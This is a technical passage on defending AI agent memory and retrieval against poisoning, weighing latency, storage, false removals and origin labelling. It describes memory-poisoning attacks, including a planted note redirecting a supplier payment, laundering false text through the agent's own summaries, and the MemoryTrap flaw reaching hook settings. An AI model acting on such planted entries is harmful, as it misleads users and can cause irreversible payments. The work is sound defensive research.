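Waiting for every index also makes slow queries more common. If each index is slow on 1% of queries and the delays are independent, the share of queries with at least one slow index is

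1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%.

If the indices share a machine and slow down together, the share stays closer to 1%. The median hardly changes in either case, so an operator who looks only at the median will miss the problem.

The agent could stop waiting once two of the three indices have answered. It would then be delayed only when at least two are slow, which happens on 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.03% of queries. memorywire does something similar, since its router skips any store that fails or exceeds its time limit. But with only two lists, a two-of-three quorum admits an entry only if it is on both. If each index finds a true entry 80% of the time, the chance of admitting it falls from 89.6% to 64%. A sensible compromise is to wait for the third index up to a fixed limit, so that the stricter rule applies to only about 3% of queries.

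### Model calls and waiting time

Calls to a language model take far longer than searches, and defences differ widely in how many they make. The user's waiting time also depends on whether the calls can run in parallel. The table assumes five retrieved entries, two seconds per call and enough capacity to run independent calls at the same time. Cordon-MAS, which Mohanty and colleagues describe as an alternative to their own system, has one model extract claims from the documents and another check them, so the answering model never reads the documents.

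| Defence | Model calls | Computing time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 s | 2 s |
| RAGDefender | 1 | 2 s | 2 s |
| BiRD | 1 | 2 s | 2 s |
| RAGuard | 6 | 12 s | 2 s |
| TriShieldRAG, models agree | 3 | 6 s | 2 s |
| TriShieldRAG, models disagree | 6 | 12 s | 4 s |
| RobustRAG, with keywords | 6 | 12 s | 4 s |
| Cordon-MAS | 3–4 | 6–8 s | 6–8 s |

Cordon-MAS makes fewer calls than RAGuard but takes three to four times as long to answer, because each step needs the previous step's result. The two-second assumption is realistic. Mohanty and colleagues took 11 to 15 minutes to run 100 questions through three versions of their system, or 2.2 to 3.0 seconds per answer, most of it spent waiting for the models.

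RAGDefender and BiRD work with vectors and word counts, which takes much less computing than a single model call, so they appear to add none in this table. BiRD, for example, still has to produce a ranking for each of the five entries as well as for the question.

RAGuard's six calls do not depend on one another, so a company running its own model can process the leave-one-out calls as a single batch, as Kumar and colleagues note. The final answer needs no seventh call, because when the filter removes one entry, the model has already answered the question without it.

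That shortcut ends after one removal. Kumar and colleagues propose repeating the procedure to deal with planted entries that support each other. A second round would test the four remaining entries, bringing the total to 10 calls, and a third would bring it to 13. The rounds must run one after another, so the waiting time would rise to four seconds for two rounds and six for three.

RobustRAG also makes six calls, but they are smaller. Its first five calls contain one entry each, and the sixth contains only keywords. RAGuard's first call contains five entries and the other five contain four each, so the model processes 25 entries' worth of text, five times as much as without a defence. If the entries are long, RAGuard needs much more computing than RobustRAG.

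ReliabilityRAG uses a second model to check every pair of separate answers for contradictions. Five entries give 10 pairs, and ten give 45. This is one reason the method uses small random samples for larger sets.

TriShieldRAG sometimes makes a second round of calls even when there is no attack. Without planted passages, its models still disagreed on at least 11 of 100 questions. Each retry takes three more calls, so the average was at least 3.3 calls per question. Mohanty and colleagues expect a working system to call the panel only when the earlier layers leave some doubt. That would save most of the calls on ordinary queries, but an attacker who gets past the earlier layers without raising doubt would also avoid the panel.

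Parallel calls also need spare capacity. A server that can work on 60 answers at once can serve 60 undefended queries, but only 10 with RAGuard. At busy times the calls would queue, and the wait for each query would move towards the total computing time of its calls. A company that rents its model pays for every call, even if the calls run in parallel. If a system waits for six parallel calls, and each is independently slow 1% of the time, then 1 − 0.99⁶ = 5.9% of queries are slow.

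### Storage for several indices

An ordinary vector index stores each component as a 4-byte number. One million entries with 768 components therefore take

1,000,000 × 768 × 4 bytes = 3.07 GB.

Many systems add a graph, usually HNSW (hierarchical navigable small world), that links each entry to near neighbours so that a search can follow links towards the query instead of checking every entry. With 64 links per entry and 4 bytes per link, the graph takes 256 bytes per entry, or 0.26 GB per million entries. With the graph, one index needs 3.33 GB and three need 9.98 GB, not counting the texts.

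Storing each component as an 8-bit number cuts the vectors to a quarter of their size but leaves the links unchanged. Three such indices need 3 × (0.77 + 0.26) = 3.07 GB, the same as the uncompressed vectors of one index. The table gives the totals for one million entries at three common vector sizes.

| Components per vector | One index | Three indices | Three indices, 8-bit vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
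| 384 | 1.79 GB | 5.38 GB | 1.92 GB |
| 768 | 3.33 GB | 9.98 GB | 3.07 GB |
| 1,024 | 4.35 GB | 13.06 GB | 3.84 GB |

Compression rounds the vectors, so entries with nearly equal similarities may swap places in the ranking. To limit this, a system can use the compressed vectors to find, say, 50 candidates and then rank those with the full vectors. It would still have to store the full vectors, but it can keep them on disk, which is cheaper than working memory.

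RAGPart stores ten averaged vectors per document, so it needs more storage than any of these designs. One million documents with 768-component vectors take 33.3 GB, including graph links. RAGPart also encodes five shorter fragments of each document instead of the whole.

These requirements matter little for one person's agent. Gowda puts the active memory of deployed agents at 100 to 1,000 entries per user. At 1,000 entries, three full indices take 10 MB, less than many phone apps. Storage becomes significant when a company keeps millions of documents in a shared store or runs separate memories for a very large number of users.

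### Deleting an entry everywhere

When the company discovers that the note about account 9020 is false, it must remove the note from every index. memorywire sends each deletion to all the stores and returns any errors separately for each store. A store that is offline then keeps the note until someone repeats the deletion.

The effect of a leftover copy of a deleted note depends on how the agent combines results from its stores. With reciprocal rank fusion (RRF), a note that only one store returns can still reach the top five. A two-of-three quorum excludes the note unless a second store also failed to delete it, so it gives some protection against maintenance errors as well as attacks.

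Some memory systems make deletion harder. Munirathinam notes that Cognee, one of the five systems memorywire supports, does not expose its internal record numbers through its public interface, so an outside program cannot delete individual records. By default, memorywire only hides deleted entries and keeps them for audits, but the operator can request permanent deletion, for example to meet a legal request.

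Copies can also remain outside the indices. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a cached answer, which the system saved to reuse for the same question, remains after the document behind it is deleted. An agent may also have written the false account number into a summary or a payment record. To find these copies, the company needs to know which entries came from which source. In tests of how to recover a poisoned store, Munirathinam found the record of each entry's source more useful than any other field. This record takes a few bytes per entry, but the agent has to save it when it writes the entry.

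### Re-encoding after a change of encoder

Training an encoder to resist attacks does not slow queries, since the encoder stays the same size. But the trained encoder maps texts to different vectors, so its query vectors do not match the stored ones, and the company has to encode the whole store again.

Mohanty and colleagues timed the encoding of two datasets on one graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Max-Q, using an encoder with 110 million parameters. HotpotQA's 5.2 million passages took 66 minutes, and MS MARCO's 8.8 million took 151 minutes. Building the indices added 2 and 5 minutes, respectively. At those speeds, encoding one million entries would take 13 to 17 minutes, and encoding a personal memory of 1,000 entries would take about a second.

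The largest Qwen3 encoder resisted attacks better than the smallest, but it has 8 billion parameters, about 73 times as many as the encoder timed above. If encoding time grew in proportion, encoding HotpotQA would take 80 hours on the same card. The actual time depends on the hardware and the length of the texts, but the company would have to repeat the encoding each time it retrained the encoder on new attacks.

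During the change, the agent can keep using the old index until the new one is ready. Keeping both temporarily takes another 3.3 GB per million entries, and the agent has to write new entries to both. With three encoders, the company can replace one at a time and continue with the other two.

Mistakes in this process are easy to miss. If the vectors shift by one row relative to the texts, the search returns fluent but wrong passages and no error message. To guard against this, Mohanty and colleagues re-encoded passages from seven places in each collection and compared them with the stored vectors. They also found that, for longer passages, adding the title to the text lowered similarity to the stored vector to between 0.43 and 0.68, so old and new entries need exactly the same preparation.

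A new encoder also needs new thresholds. In Gowda's tests with six encoders, MEMSAD's usual setting (κ = 2) rejected 9% to 14% of legitimate entries with BGE-Large and none with the other five. Raising κ to 2.5 stopped these false rejections but let through more of the entries planted by the InjecMEM attack. The company would have to repeat such tests after every retraining, and the tests may well take longer than the re-encoding.

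### How faster search can hide a true entry

Large stores rarely compare a query with every vector. TriShieldRAG's index for Natural Questions divides 2.68 million passages into 6,550 clusters. It compares the query with the centre of each cluster and then searches only the nearest ones. Searching fewer clusters is faster but can miss a relevant passage in a neighbouring cluster.

Mohanty and colleagues argue that this helps attackers. A planted passage sits very close to the query, so the fast search will find it, while some of the honest passages go missing. If the top-k should contain n planted entries, and the search finds a share r of the honest ones, they put the poison share at

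n / (n + r(k − n)).

With one planted passage among five, an exact search gives 1/5 = 20%. The table shows the results with fewer clusters. Recall@5 is the share of the true five nearest passages that the faster search finds. The number of comparisons is estimated for clusters of equal size and includes the 6,550 centres.

| Clusters searched | Vector comparisons | Recall@5 | Poison share |
|---|---|---|---|
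| 1 | 7,000 | 72% | 25.8% |
| 4 | 8,200 | 91% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 9,800 | 96% | 20.7% |
| 16 | 13,100 | 98% | 20.3% |
| 32 | 19,700 | 98% | 20.3% |

The first row corrects a small error in Mohanty and colleagues' paper, which gives 26.3%. At a recall of 72%, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.72 × 4) = 25.8%, and 26.3% would need a recall of 70%. Both figures are above 21.4%, the point at which planted passages in this collection start to look more consistent than genuine ones.

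They even say that an operator who tunes the index only for speed can cross this point with no planted passage. That cannot be right, because the formula gives a poison share of zero when n = 0, so the attacker needs at least one passage in the results.

The formula also treats each missed passage as an empty place in the results. A search for five passages normally fills that place with the next passage it finds, and each cluster here holds about 400 passages. The poison share then stays at 20% unless the replacement is also planted, which could easily happen if the attacker planted several entries and some ranked just below the top five.

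The more likely harm is that the search misses the true entry. The false note about Alder repeats the wording of June's question, so it probably falls in the same cluster. The true note from March uses different words and may fall in the next one. If the search covers only one cluster, the agent may receive the false note and four irrelevant ones. No query-time check can then compare 9020 with 4417, because 4417 is not among the results.

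To avoid this, the system can search 16 clusters instead of one and find 98% of the nearest passages instead of 72%. This takes fewer than twice as many comparisons, because most of the work in the fastest setting, searching one cluster, is comparing the query with the 6,550 cluster centres. The extra 6,100 comparisons take far less computing than a single call to a language model.

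## How much legitimate memory do the defences withhold?

Even when the search finds the true note about Alder, a defence may mistake it for a planted one and remove it. This can happen without an attacker, because defences check every entry the agent saves or retrieves, and nearly all of those entries are legitimate.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an agent saves 10,000 entries and one of them is planted. A filter detects 90% of planted entries and wrongly removes 2% of honest ones. On average it removes 0.9 planted entries and 9,999 × 0.02 = 200 honest ones, or about 222 honest entries for each planted one. In general,

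honest entries removed per planted entry removed = f(1 − π) / (dπ),

where d is the detection rate, f the false-removal rate and π the share of entries that are planted.

| Planted entries | Honest entries removed per planted one |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 222 |

Catching more planted entries hardly improves the ratio of honest to planted entries removed. At the lowest attack rate, a filter that caught every planted entry would still remove 200 honest entries for each planted one. Removing only one honest entry per planted entry would require cutting the false-removal rate from 2% to 0.009%, and a test on 50 or 100 honest entries cannot measure a rate that low. Published tests also tend to contain far more attacks than an agent would meet. In the MemShield tests, for instance, two thirds of the retrieved sets contained planted entries.

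In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) tested a detector that raised false alarms in 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions. If 1% of sessions were attacks, at most 3.85% of its alarms would be real.

Stacking filters adds to the losses. If four filters each remove 3% of honest entries and their mistakes are independent, together they remove

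1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%.

At that rate, an agent that retrieves five honest entries would lose at least one of them on 46% of queries (1 − 0.97²⁰). If all four filters made the same mistakes, they would still withhold only 3% of honest entries. Layers that look at different evidence therefore catch more attacks, but they also make more kinds of mistake.

### Four defences on ordinary conversations

In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) measured these losses without an attack. The tests used LoCoMo, a public set of long conversations with questions about what the speakers said. Bhowmik kept the first 150 turns of five conversations and 255 questions that those turns covered. For 55 of the questions, the right response was to decline, because the conversation did not support an answer.

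The agent used Mem0 as its memory and retrieved ten entries per question. One model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, extracted the memories, answered the questions and ran the two defences that need a language model. Bhowmik changed only the defence and ran each version three times. The four defences were:

- **Sanitisation** compares each turn with eight patterns typical of attacks, such as an order to ignore previous instructions.
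- **Provenance checking** blocks turns that did not come from the user.
- **Anomaly detection** has the model label each turn as suspicious or harmless before the agent extracts any memories from it.
- **The reranker** has the model judge each retrieved entry and keep or drop it. Despite its name, it does not change the order of the entries.

The table compares each defence with the undefended agent. It gives extra tokens as a share of the tokens the undefended agent used, and accuracy on the 200 questions that had an answer.

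| Defence | Honest material removed | Extra tokens | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitisation | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.7 |
| Provenance checking | 0 of 2,250 turns | 0% | +0.8 |
| Anomaly detection | 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%) | 1.5% | +4.7 |
| Reranker | 169 of 7,650 judgements (2.2%) | 3.0% | +0.6 |
| All four | 9 turns and 1.3% of judgements | 4.5% | +4.7 |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the 95% intervals extended 2.4 to 4.6 points either side of the estimates, so the evaluation could have missed a real loss of one or two points. It could not reveal any loss from provenance checking, because LoCoMo does not record where a turn came from and the system treated every turn as the user's.

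Bhowmik does not count the 4.7-point gain as a benefit. Anomaly detection blocked the same three turns in every run, and each blocked turn changed the memories that Mem0 extracted afterwards, so the agent was answering from a different memory. Such differences alone can change results substantially. In one conversation, accuracy rose by 9 points with provenance checking, although it had blocked nothing.

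The stacked version gives little evidence about how false removals add up, because the write-time defences were almost never triggered. It used about as many tokens as its two model-based parts combined, and its accuracy matched that of anomaly detection in every conversation.

### Why accuracy did not reveal the losses

The reranker dropped 2.2% of the entries it judged. Because it judged ten entries for every question, it withheld at least one from 14.9% of questions. An outside annotator examined 50 of the drops without seeing how the agent had answered, and left four unclear cases for Bhowmik to decide. Only 2 of the 50 drops had any justification in the entry's content. Of the other 48, 26 removed an entry relevant to the question and 22 removed an unrelated one.

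The undefended agent answered correctly and the defended one wrongly in only 3 of those 26 cases. If 3 in every 50 drops make an answer wrong, the reranker's 169 drops would have done so for about ten of 765 answers, or 1.3%. This rough estimate comes from a small sample, but it is well inside the measured interval of −2.6 to +3.8 points. After a majority vote over the three runs, four questions went from right to wrong with the reranker, and six went from wrong to right.

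Accuracy therefore measures whether the agent could manage without the missing entries, which depends on what else it retrieved. An agent asked about a conversation may find the same fact in several places, but one asked for Alder's account may have only the March note. Dropping that note would determine the outcome of the payment.

Frequent false alarms can noticeably reduce the share of tasks an agent completes. Bhowmik cites AgentDojo, a test of agents that use tools, in which a detector of hidden instructions cut GPT-4o's task completion rate when there was no attack from 69.0% to 41.5%.

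### A change of model that looked like a cost

An earlier version of *The Price of Safety* reported that the reranker lowered accuracy by 4.4 points. In that version, GPT-4o-mini judged the entries and answered the questions whenever the reranker was on, while Gemini answered for the undefended agent. The comparison therefore changed the answering model as well as the defence, and no error message appeared.

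To separate the effect of the model from that of the defence, Bhowmik had GPT-4o-mini answer from the same memories with no defence. Changing the model alone lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, and adding the reranker lowered it by a further 1.5, though neither figure differed detectably from zero. With Gemini in both roles, the estimated loss disappeared. Two thirds of the accuracy loss attributed to the defence had come from the change of model. Other studies could easily make the same mistake if they run a defence on a cheaper model than the agent's own.

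### Errors at writing and errors at retrieval

A write-time screen checks each entry once. If it wrongly rejects Alder's genuine email in March, the agent never learns the new account number, and correcting the screen in April does not recover the entry unless the system kept a copy. In the extreme case, the trust screen that Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested with GPT-4o-mini left the memory empty.

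Blocking even a small amount of legitimate text can also change many of the agent's answers. After anomaly detection blocked a single turn in one LoCoMo conversation, only 31% of the agent's answers matched the undefended agent's word for word. All of them matched with sanitisation, which blocked nothing.

A query-time check leaves the entry in the store, so the operator can undo a mistake by correcting the check. Until then, the mistake can recur whenever someone asks a related question. Bhowmik's reranker dropped each affected entry 2.4 times on average. It assessed every entry without the question or the conversation the entry came from, so its input included nothing new that might change a wrong decision. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens, but has not tested this.

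The two stages also make different numbers of decisions. The company in the previous section adds 200 entries and handles 2,000 requests a day. Suppose each request retrieves five entries and, to use an invented rate, either stage wrongly removes 2% of the honest entries it checks. A write-time screen would then reject 4 honest entries a day, while a query-time check would withhold one 200 times a day. After a year, the write-time screen would have permanently lost 1,460 of 73,000 entries, while the query-time check would have permanently lost none. In Bhowmik's test, the reranker fired more than five times as often as anomaly detection, but the two used different prompts and saw different text, so the stage may not explain the difference.

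Any check that calls a model also needs a rule for when the call fails. Bhowmik's earlier code let the entry through, which would admit planted entries during an outage. Blocking the entry instead would withhold legitimate memory.

### Rules that remove something by default

Some defences remove a fixed part of what the agent retrieves whenever a condition holds. If nobody has planted malicious memories, everything these defences remove is legitimate.

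TriShieldRAG's retry works this way when its three models disagree. Mohanty and colleagues found that, without an attack, the models sometimes disagreed only because they had phrased the same fact differently, so the retry discarded honest passages for 11 of 100 questions. With one planted passage, it discarded them for 6. They also blame these discards for the 2% of unattacked questions on which the system gave the attacker's answer.

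The number fell to zero with three planted passages, although the models then disagreed more often than with no planted passages. It probably fell because the planted passages were labelled as poisoned, which likely led the retry to discard them first. Honest passages would be less protected if the planted ones were unlabelled.

TriShieldRAG safeguards against false removals only in its second layer. That layer drops passages with a trust score below 0.35, and a passage from an approved source always passes because its source alone gives it at least 0.45. The retry in the third layer removes the lowest-ranked passages however high their scores are, so it can discard even passages from approved sources.

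Li and colleagues report that CoordGuard's always-on mode intervened on 92% of questions with an attack and 90% without one, so an intervention is almost no evidence of an attack. In a later test, A-MemGuard's checker flagged about 45% of legitimate entries.

A threshold reduces these interventions. Li and colleagues scored 500 honest retrievals and set CoordGuard to intervene only on scores that few of those retrievals reached. When they aimed for false interventions on 5%, 10% and 20% of unattacked questions, the measured rates were 5.4%, 9.6% and 20.6%. At the 10% setting, CoordGuard intervened on 51% of attacked questions, and 32.5% of attacks succeeded. The model answered 30.8% of unattacked questions correctly at this setting, compared with 32.8% without a filter.

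Even at this setting, most interventions in normal use would be false. If one question in 1,000 were under attack, CoordGuard would intervene on about 190 unattacked questions for each attacked one, and the always-on mode would intervene on nearly 1,000.

Replacing the removed passages with the next most relevant ones recovers much of the loss. In Li and colleagues' test on unattacked questions where the always-on mode had removed a group of passages, the model answered 14.5% correctly without replacements and 27.9% with them, compared with 21.9% with no filter. However, the main version of this test kept planted passages out of the lower ranks, where the replacements came from. When the researchers forced the removed passages into the pool of replacements, refilling by relevance brought them back.

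### Facts that only one index finds

Cross-index consensus withholds entries without judging them suspicious. An honest entry is lost simply because too few indices return it.

Pathmanathan and colleagues compared RAGPart's usual vote among its ten databases with intersection across all ten, using a collection of financial questions. The table gives the share of queries that retrieved at least one relevant document when there was no attack.

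| Encoder | No defence | Voting | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 58% | 36% | 19% |
| ANCE | 33% | 18% | 10% |
| Multilingual E5 | 79% | 60% | 32% |
| GTE Large | 64% | 43% | 25% |

Intersection kept a relevant document for about half as many queries as voting did. But under the fluent-paraphrase attack, an average of 3% of queries retrieved a malicious document with intersection, compared with 9% with voting and 90% without a defence. Pathmanathan and colleagues judged intersection impractical and used voting in their main tests.

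One encoder produced all ten databases from the same documents, so they are not independent indices. Cutting documents into fragments causes part of the loss under both rules. When no document appeared on all ten lists, the system picked documents at random from the combined results, so some of the successes in the intersection figures are due to chance.

Indices of different types may return even fewer documents in common. *ReasonIR* (2025), which introduced one of the encoders compared earlier, reports that on a set of difficult search tasks its encoder and BM25 shared only about 28% of their top 100 documents, and at most 53.5% of the relevant documents they found. Suppose each search finds 100 relevant documents and 53 are the same. Pooling the lists would give the agent 147 relevant documents, while keeping only the documents found by both would give it 53.

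*A Replication Study of Dense Passage Retriever* (2021) likewise found little overlap between keyword and vector results, and concluded that the two methods work in very different ways. Hybrid search benefits from those differences, but loses that benefit under a strict agreement rule.

The defences mainly withhold unusual facts. No published test appears to measure recall under a two-of-three quorum of separately built indices, so the next table is illustrative. It assumes that each of three indices finds a common fact 95% of the time. A rare fact, such as a note with unusual wording, is assumed to have a 90% chance of appearing in one index and a 20% chance in each of the others. The table also assumes that the indices fail independently.

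| Entry must be on | Common fact admitted | Rare fact admitted |
|---|---|---|
| At least one list | 99.99% | 93.6% |
| At least two lists | 99.3% | 32.8% |
| All three lists | 85.7% | 3.6% |

This problem would barely lower average recall. If 5% of the facts in a test were rare, the two-of-three quorum would withhold two thirds of them and still have a recall of 96%.

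## Which layers suit a fast agent, and which a high-security one?

A layer that withholds some rare facts can still be worth having if it prevents enough fraud. As a rule, an operator should add a layer when

attack frequency × reduction in ASR × loss per successful attack > running cost + cost of false removals,

with both sides measured per query. Suppose one query in 10,000 is under attack, a successful attack costs $5,000, and the layer cuts the ASR from 40% to 10%. The layer then prevents an average loss of

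1/10,000 × 0.30 × $5,000 = $0.15 per query.

Suppose the layer makes five extra model calls per query at $0.01 each. It also withholds a needed entry on 1% of queries, and an employee then spends $4 worth of time finding the fact elsewhere. The total cost per query is $0.05 + $0.04 = $0.09, so the layer is worth adding. If it withheld a needed entry on 3% of queries, the cost would be $0.17 and the company would do better without it.

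Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits:

| Situation | Most the layer should cost per query |
|---|---|
| As above | $0.15 |
| Another layer already cut the ASR to 10%, and this one cuts it to 5% | $0.025 |
| One query in a million is under attack | $0.0015 |
| A successful attack costs $20 | $0.0006 |

The reduction in attack success rate should be measured against an adaptive attacker. TriShieldRAG's 78-point reduction on Natural Questions would justify spending $0.39 per query, but when the attacker picks the best option, the reduction is only 17 points and would justify $0.085.

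Attack frequency is the hardest term to estimate. Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* cites a Microsoft count from February 2026 of 50 attempts involving 31 companies in 60 days, but the rate can't be calculated without the number of queries. An operator can calculate the break-even point instead. At $0.09 per query, the layer above pays for itself if attackers target more than about one query in 17,000. The rule also uses average losses, and a hospital may reasonably pay more than the average to avoid a death.

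### A fast design: the voice assistant

Suppose a voice assistant should start speaking within one second, and its language model needs 700 ms to begin. That leaves 300 ms for memory. A parallel search of about 30 ms fits, and so would a 120 ms reranker, but a two-second model call does not. Most of the checking therefore has to happen when the assistant saves an entry, since nobody is waiting then:

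1. When the assistant saves an entry, rules and vector comparisons check it at once. A language model reads new entries later, in the background, and flags doubtful ones.
2. When the user speaks, the assistant runs one hybrid search.
3. If the results include a flagged entry that matters to the request, the assistant says that it is checking and runs the slower verification.

If 2% of queries need a two-second verification, the average wait rises by only 40 ms, although those users wait well over a second.

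Agent Memory Guard, open-source software from OWASP, a non-profit project for software security, could do the first check. It screens reads and writes, and can allow, redact, quarantine or block an entry. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* reports a median delay of 59 microseconds. In a test of 55 cases, it caught 37 of 40 attacks and flagged none of 15 harmless samples, though with so few harmless samples the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18%. Two of the three missed attacks were access tokens slightly longer than the pattern the detector looks for. The detectors cover injected instructions, leaked secrets, oversized entries and changes to protected fields, so a politely worded false claim would pass all of them.

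The main weakness of the fast design is that an entry that raises no flag gets no further check, and hybrid search tends to rank it highly if it repeats the user's words. A planted entry can also take effect before the background model reads it. The operator should therefore limit what the assistant can do based on its memory. It might choose music or suggest a restaurant freely, but ask the user before it buys or sends anything.

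### A high-security design: payments and medical records

An agent that pays suppliers can usually wait minutes or hours, so the company can add slower layers. When the email about account 9020 arrives, the agent puts its note in quarantine, a holding area that the search does not cover. A reviewer phones Alder on the number in the finance department's register, not one given in the email. When an employee later asks for the payment, the language model produces a separate answer from each retrieved entry, and the agent compares the account numbers in those answers with the register. An employee approves the first payment to any new account after seeing the account number, its source and any conflict.

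If the company saves 200 entries a day and each review takes three minutes, reviewing all of them would take ten hours. Reviewing only the 5% that concern accounts, permissions or other high-risk matters would take 30 minutes.

| Layer | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|
| Quarantine | Entries that deceive the reviewer, and true changes that arrive late |
| Separately controlled register | Errors or fraud by people who can edit it, and facts it does not contain |
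| Isolated answers | Results in which most entries are planted, and questions that need two entries together |
| Human approval | Approvals given out of habit, and false answers that lead to no recorded action |

Holding new medical records for review can be dangerous. If a note about a new penicillin allergy waits overnight, the agent may suggest penicillin in the meantime. A hospital could let the agent show such a note at once, marked as unconfirmed, and use it to pause a prescription but never to start one. An attacker could then delay treatment by planting false allergies, but a clinician would see the warning and could check it.

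### Inspect first, or store now and remove later?

Whether to hold new entries back or store them at once depends on how much the delay costs compared with the fraud it prevents.

Suppose holding an entry for inspection costs the company an average of $0.10 in delay and staff time, or $20 a day for 200 entries. One entry in 10,000 is planted, so one arrives every 50 days. If the agent stores it at once, it has a 40% chance of causing a $5,000 loss before anyone removes it. The average loss is

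0.02 × 0.40 × $5,000 = $40 a day,

so quarantine is worth the cost if inspection catches more than half of the planted entries. With a loss of only $20 per attack, the average would be $0.16 a day, and the company should store entries at once.

Planted entries can be removed later only if someone checks the memory again. According to Vectorize's *Building Policies*, the documentation for a commercial memory system, a new screening rule applies only to new entries. An operator who learns of a new attack therefore has to search the old entries separately. Agent Memory Guard can restore the whole memory from an earlier snapshot, which is quick but presumably also discards the legitimate entries saved since then.

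Planted text may also have spread beyond the memory. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes MemoryTrap, a flaw that Cisco researchers found in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A user who copied a software project and agreed to install its packages could let malicious text into the agent's persistent memory. The text also reached the global settings for hooks, which are scripts the agent runs automatically, and affected later sessions in other projects. Deleting the memory entry would not have removed the hook. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model trusts most.

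Deleting a memory entry cannot reverse a payment the agent has already made because of it, so it is sensible to quarantine entries that could lead to an irreversible action and store the rest immediately. Another option is to store every entry immediately but prevent the agent from using some of them to justify an action.

### Authority that depends on origin

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, proposes a system of this kind called TMA-NM (Tamper-evident Memory Authority, Non-Malleable). The argument for it has four steps:

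1. Most defences decide whether an entry may justify an action from its content or from its lineage, the record of which earlier entries it came from.
2. An attacker can make both look better without any trustworthy source confirming the claim. The agent may summarise a false email in its own words, a trusted tool may repeat the attacker's text, or several planted entries may agree with one another. Louck calls this laundering.
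3. A defence that trusts the laundered version more than the original will let some attacks through.
4. The system should therefore label each entry by the channel it arrived through, and everything derived from the entry should keep that label.

Let D(x) be the trust a defence assigns to entry x, and let τ be a sequence of laundering steps. The defence is non-malleable if D(τ(x)) ≤ D(x) for every x and τ.

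A separate study, *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), supports the second step. Xu and colleagues had language models summarise outside text for an agent's memory without telling them to track sources. On tasks adapted from the AgentDojo benchmark, 96% to 100% of the summaries presented the outside text as the user's own history or an established procedure. When Qwen2.5-14B wrote the summaries, 93% of a set of synthetic attacks led to an unauthorised action. The paper proposes a similar defence, in which each claim has only as much authority as its least trusted source.

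Under TMA-NM, only content from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. The agent's own notes can inform an action, but a note based on outside content stays untrusted. If an account number came from outside, the agent can pay it only if two independent trusted sources, such as the register and the bank, confirm the number, or if the user gives a single-use approval for that exact account and amount. Alder's genuine email about account 4417 gets the same treatment as the false one about 9020, because TMA-NM does not distinguish genuine emails from false ones.

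Louck tested five approaches with eight language models. The laundering column averages the three routes above.

| Defence | ASR, direct attack | ASR, laundered attack | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 100% |
| Tracking within one session only | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% |

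TMA-NM also stopped all 1,152 attempts using four published attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence. Its check takes 1.3 microseconds, compared with about two seconds for a language model judge. The drawback is extra work for the user, because TMA-NM always prompted them for approval when a legitimate action relied on outside information that nothing else confirmed.

Another test varied how strict a language model judge was. At the strictest setting, it stopped every laundered attack but also blocked every legitimate action. When it allowed all legitimate actions, at least 26% of attacks got through.

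The zeros follow largely from the test's assumptions. The system labelled every channel correctly, and its rule blocked exactly the actions that counted as successful attacks. The content defence in the table was also easy to beat, because it accepted a value if any supporting entry looked harmless. Louck's computer-checked proof covers a small model with three memory slots and at most two sessions, and a partly manual argument extends it to larger models.

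When attackers controlled two independent trusted sources, 67% of attacks succeeded. Requiring three sources brought the rate back to zero. Two sources that depend on the same provider should count as one, so a company would have to know where its suppliers get their data. In a working agent, the system must also trace which entry an account number came from, and Louck concedes that this tracing could fail if the model assembles the number from several fragments.

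TMA-NM controls only the agent's actions, not its answers. If an employee asks for Alder's account number, the agent may still reply with 9020. It should show that the number came from an outside email, but the employee could overlook this and make the payment by hand.

### How MemLineage differs

MemLineage, which Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, developed, also tries to keep the label of outside text through later summaries. It signs each entry and records which entries the model had read when it wrote a new one. Each link from an earlier entry p to a new entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much p influenced c. Labels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and

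label(c) = the highest label(p) among earlier entries with w(p, c) > τ.

The operator sets the threshold τ. If no link exceeds it, MemLineage treats the new entry as trusted. Suppose a language model estimates the first link's weight at 0.9, and the weight falls by 30% with each new summary. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.22. With τ = 0.3, this link is below the threshold, so MemLineage treats the false account number as trusted.

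Laundering exploits this weakness, but MemLineage also has a coarse setting that gives every entry the model has read a weight of 1, so repeated summaries keep the external label. The 47% in the table above comes from a version of lineage in which laundering can break the link, so it may not apply to the coarse setting. The coarse setting still fails if the agent writes an entry without recording what it read. A strict mode covers this case by refusing sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded source, but it also blocked one of four harmless tasks, in which the user had saved an instruction to send an email.

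In scripted tests, MemLineage stopped all three types of attack, while signatures alone stopped one. Ouyang and Hou also tried six banking attacks on an agent set up to obey text from its tools. All six succeeded without a defence and none with MemLineage.

The agent completed two of the six original tasks when MemLineage only refused the malicious payments, and four when it replaced the attacker's details with trusted ones. In the Alder case, MemLineage would replace 9020 with 4417 from the register, and the agent would continue. The benchmark supplied the trusted details in these tests, but a company would need its own reliable source. Saving an entry took about 0.2 ms and checking eight retrieved entries about 0.7 ms, so origin checks are quick enough for fast agents too.

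### When a trusted source is wrong

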